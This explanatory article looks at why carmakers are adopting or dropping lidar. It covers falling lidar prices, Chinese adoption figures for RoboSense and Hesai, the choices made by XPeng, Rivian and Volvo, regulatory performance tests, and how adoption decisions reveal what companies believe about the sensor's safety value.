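The blogger dshr argues that Tesla's cost argument against lidar might have been true five years ago, but that it assumed lidar would not get cheaper as electronics usually do. Lidar has since become cheaper. This doesn't affect Tesla's other arguments, which concern sensor conflicts and engineers' time.

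### What other carmakers chose

Lidar has spread fastest in China. By the end of September 2026, 36 carmakers and large suppliers, including BYD, Geely and Volkswagen, had chosen RoboSense lidars for 197 models, 91 of which were in production (杨, 2026, *速腾聚创2026Q3营收6.73亿元，同比增长65.2%*). Some of these models have one main lidar and additional lidars to cover blind spots. Lidar is no longer only for expensive models, as Hesai has won an order from Wuling for mass-market cars.

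A growing car market can't explain the increase. 赵 (2026) reports in *速腾聚创三季度激光雷达ADAS销量逆势增200%* that Chinese passenger-car sales fell 22% in the first nine months of 2026, while RoboSense's sales of lidars for driver assistance rose 139%. Hesai's finance chief said carmakers' lower sales targets had held back the company's orders, but its shipments of driver-assistance lidars still grew by two-thirds in the third quarter.

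Lidar now comes as standard on "most Chinese EVs", according to dshr. Based on sales figures, that is possible but probably an overestimate. Hesai had 43% of China's market for main car lidars in September. If all its driver-assistance lidars that quarter were main lidars for Chinese cars, the whole market would have been about 1.5 million lidars. People in China bought about 2.5 million electric and plug-in hybrid cars in an average quarter this year, so the upper estimate for the share with lidar is about 60%. The true share is lower, because some of those lidars covered blind spots, were exported or went into petrol cars.

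By contrast, XPeng, another Chinese carmaker, left lidar out of the P7+ saloon it launched in November 2024, although it had been among the first to sell cars with lidar. XPeng said its new cameras could cope with glare and darkness, and later argued that lidar data contributed little to a driving model trained mainly on video. The P7+ still had radars and ultrasonic sensors, unlike Tesla's camera-only design.

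The American carmaker Rivian, which already used cameras and radar, announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2 model from late 2026. It said it was adding lidar to supply detailed three-dimensional data, provide redundancy and improve detection in rare situations. Its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, has also cited the fall in lidar's price.

Volvo's decision to drop lidar came from a dispute with a supplier and had little to do with either argument, so it isn't evidence in favor of cameras. Volvo had made a lidar from the American company Luminar standard on its EX90, then dropped it from the 2026 models and ended the contract. Volvo said it wanted to limit its supply-chain risk and that Luminar had failed to meet its obligations. Luminar filed for bankruptcy in December 2025.

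Luminar's failure also left Western carmakers with one fewer alternative to Chinese lidar. The US Defense Department put Hesai on its list of Chinese military companies in 2024, a label Hesai disputes. The listing doesn't stop private carmakers from buying Hesai's sensors, but it makes depending on them riskier. A carmaker in Detroit may therefore be unable, in practice, to get the $200 price available in Shanghai.

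### Rules that favour lidar without requiring it

In July and August 2026 China began to introduce mandatory safety standards for driver assistance and automated driving. Zhao reports that carmakers are responding with a wider safety margin, better sensors and fuller combinations of them, though they are not legally required to fit lidar.

A performance test can still lead a carmaker to add another sensor. Suppose a car must pass ten separate runs. If a camera-only version stops in time on 97% of runs, it would pass all ten only 74% of the time. If lidar raised the success rate on each run to 99.5%, the car would pass all ten 95% of the time. A carmaker facing a delayed launch might pay $125 for that improvement, even if the difference were much smaller on ordinary roads.

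European rules also leave the choice of sensor open. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, sets a minimum forward detection range of 46 m for cars that use the system at up to 60 km/h, but doesn't specify how the car must achieve it. Early Level 3 cars from Mercedes-Benz used lidar, and Hesai says its Level 3 project with Mercedes is on schedule. At Level 3 the manufacturer can't rely on a driver to notice an obstacle the system has missed, so a second way of measuring distance is more valuable.

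### What adoption can show

A carmaker fits lidar when it expects the sensor to bring in more than it costs. A company that thinks lidar is worth $500 per car in higher prices, easier approval and fewer complaints will leave it out at $1,000 and include it at $200, even if it has learned nothing new about safety. Lidar use in China grew rapidly after prices fell steeply, so lower prices could explain much of that growth.

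Marketing matters too, because buyers can see a lidar above the windscreen but not a better-trained network. If rivals advertise lidar, a carmaker may include it so that its own cars don't look cheap. Hesai's chief executive, Yifan Li, told KrASIA that safety would not improve unless lidar became cheap enough to install in all vehicles, though his company sells lidar.

Robotaxi operators pay for their own crashes, so they have a stronger incentive to judge safety correctly, and most of them use lidar. But as lidar gets cheaper, their choice becomes weaker evidence that they think it helps much, because even a small expected benefit justifies spending a third of a cent per mile. A company's refusal to use a cheap sensor is better evidence of what it believes. XPeng and Tesla must think, perhaps wrongly, that lidar adds very little or that making it work with the rest of the system costs much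 more than the sensor itself.

Where a carmaker sells the same car with and without lidar, insurers could compare injury claims per mile between the two versions and learn more than anyone can by counting the models that have lidar. They would have to adjust for any other features that come with the lidar version and for differences between buyers, since people who pay for the better-equipped car may drive differently. The result would apply only to supervised driving, so it would probably understate what lidar adds to a driverless car.
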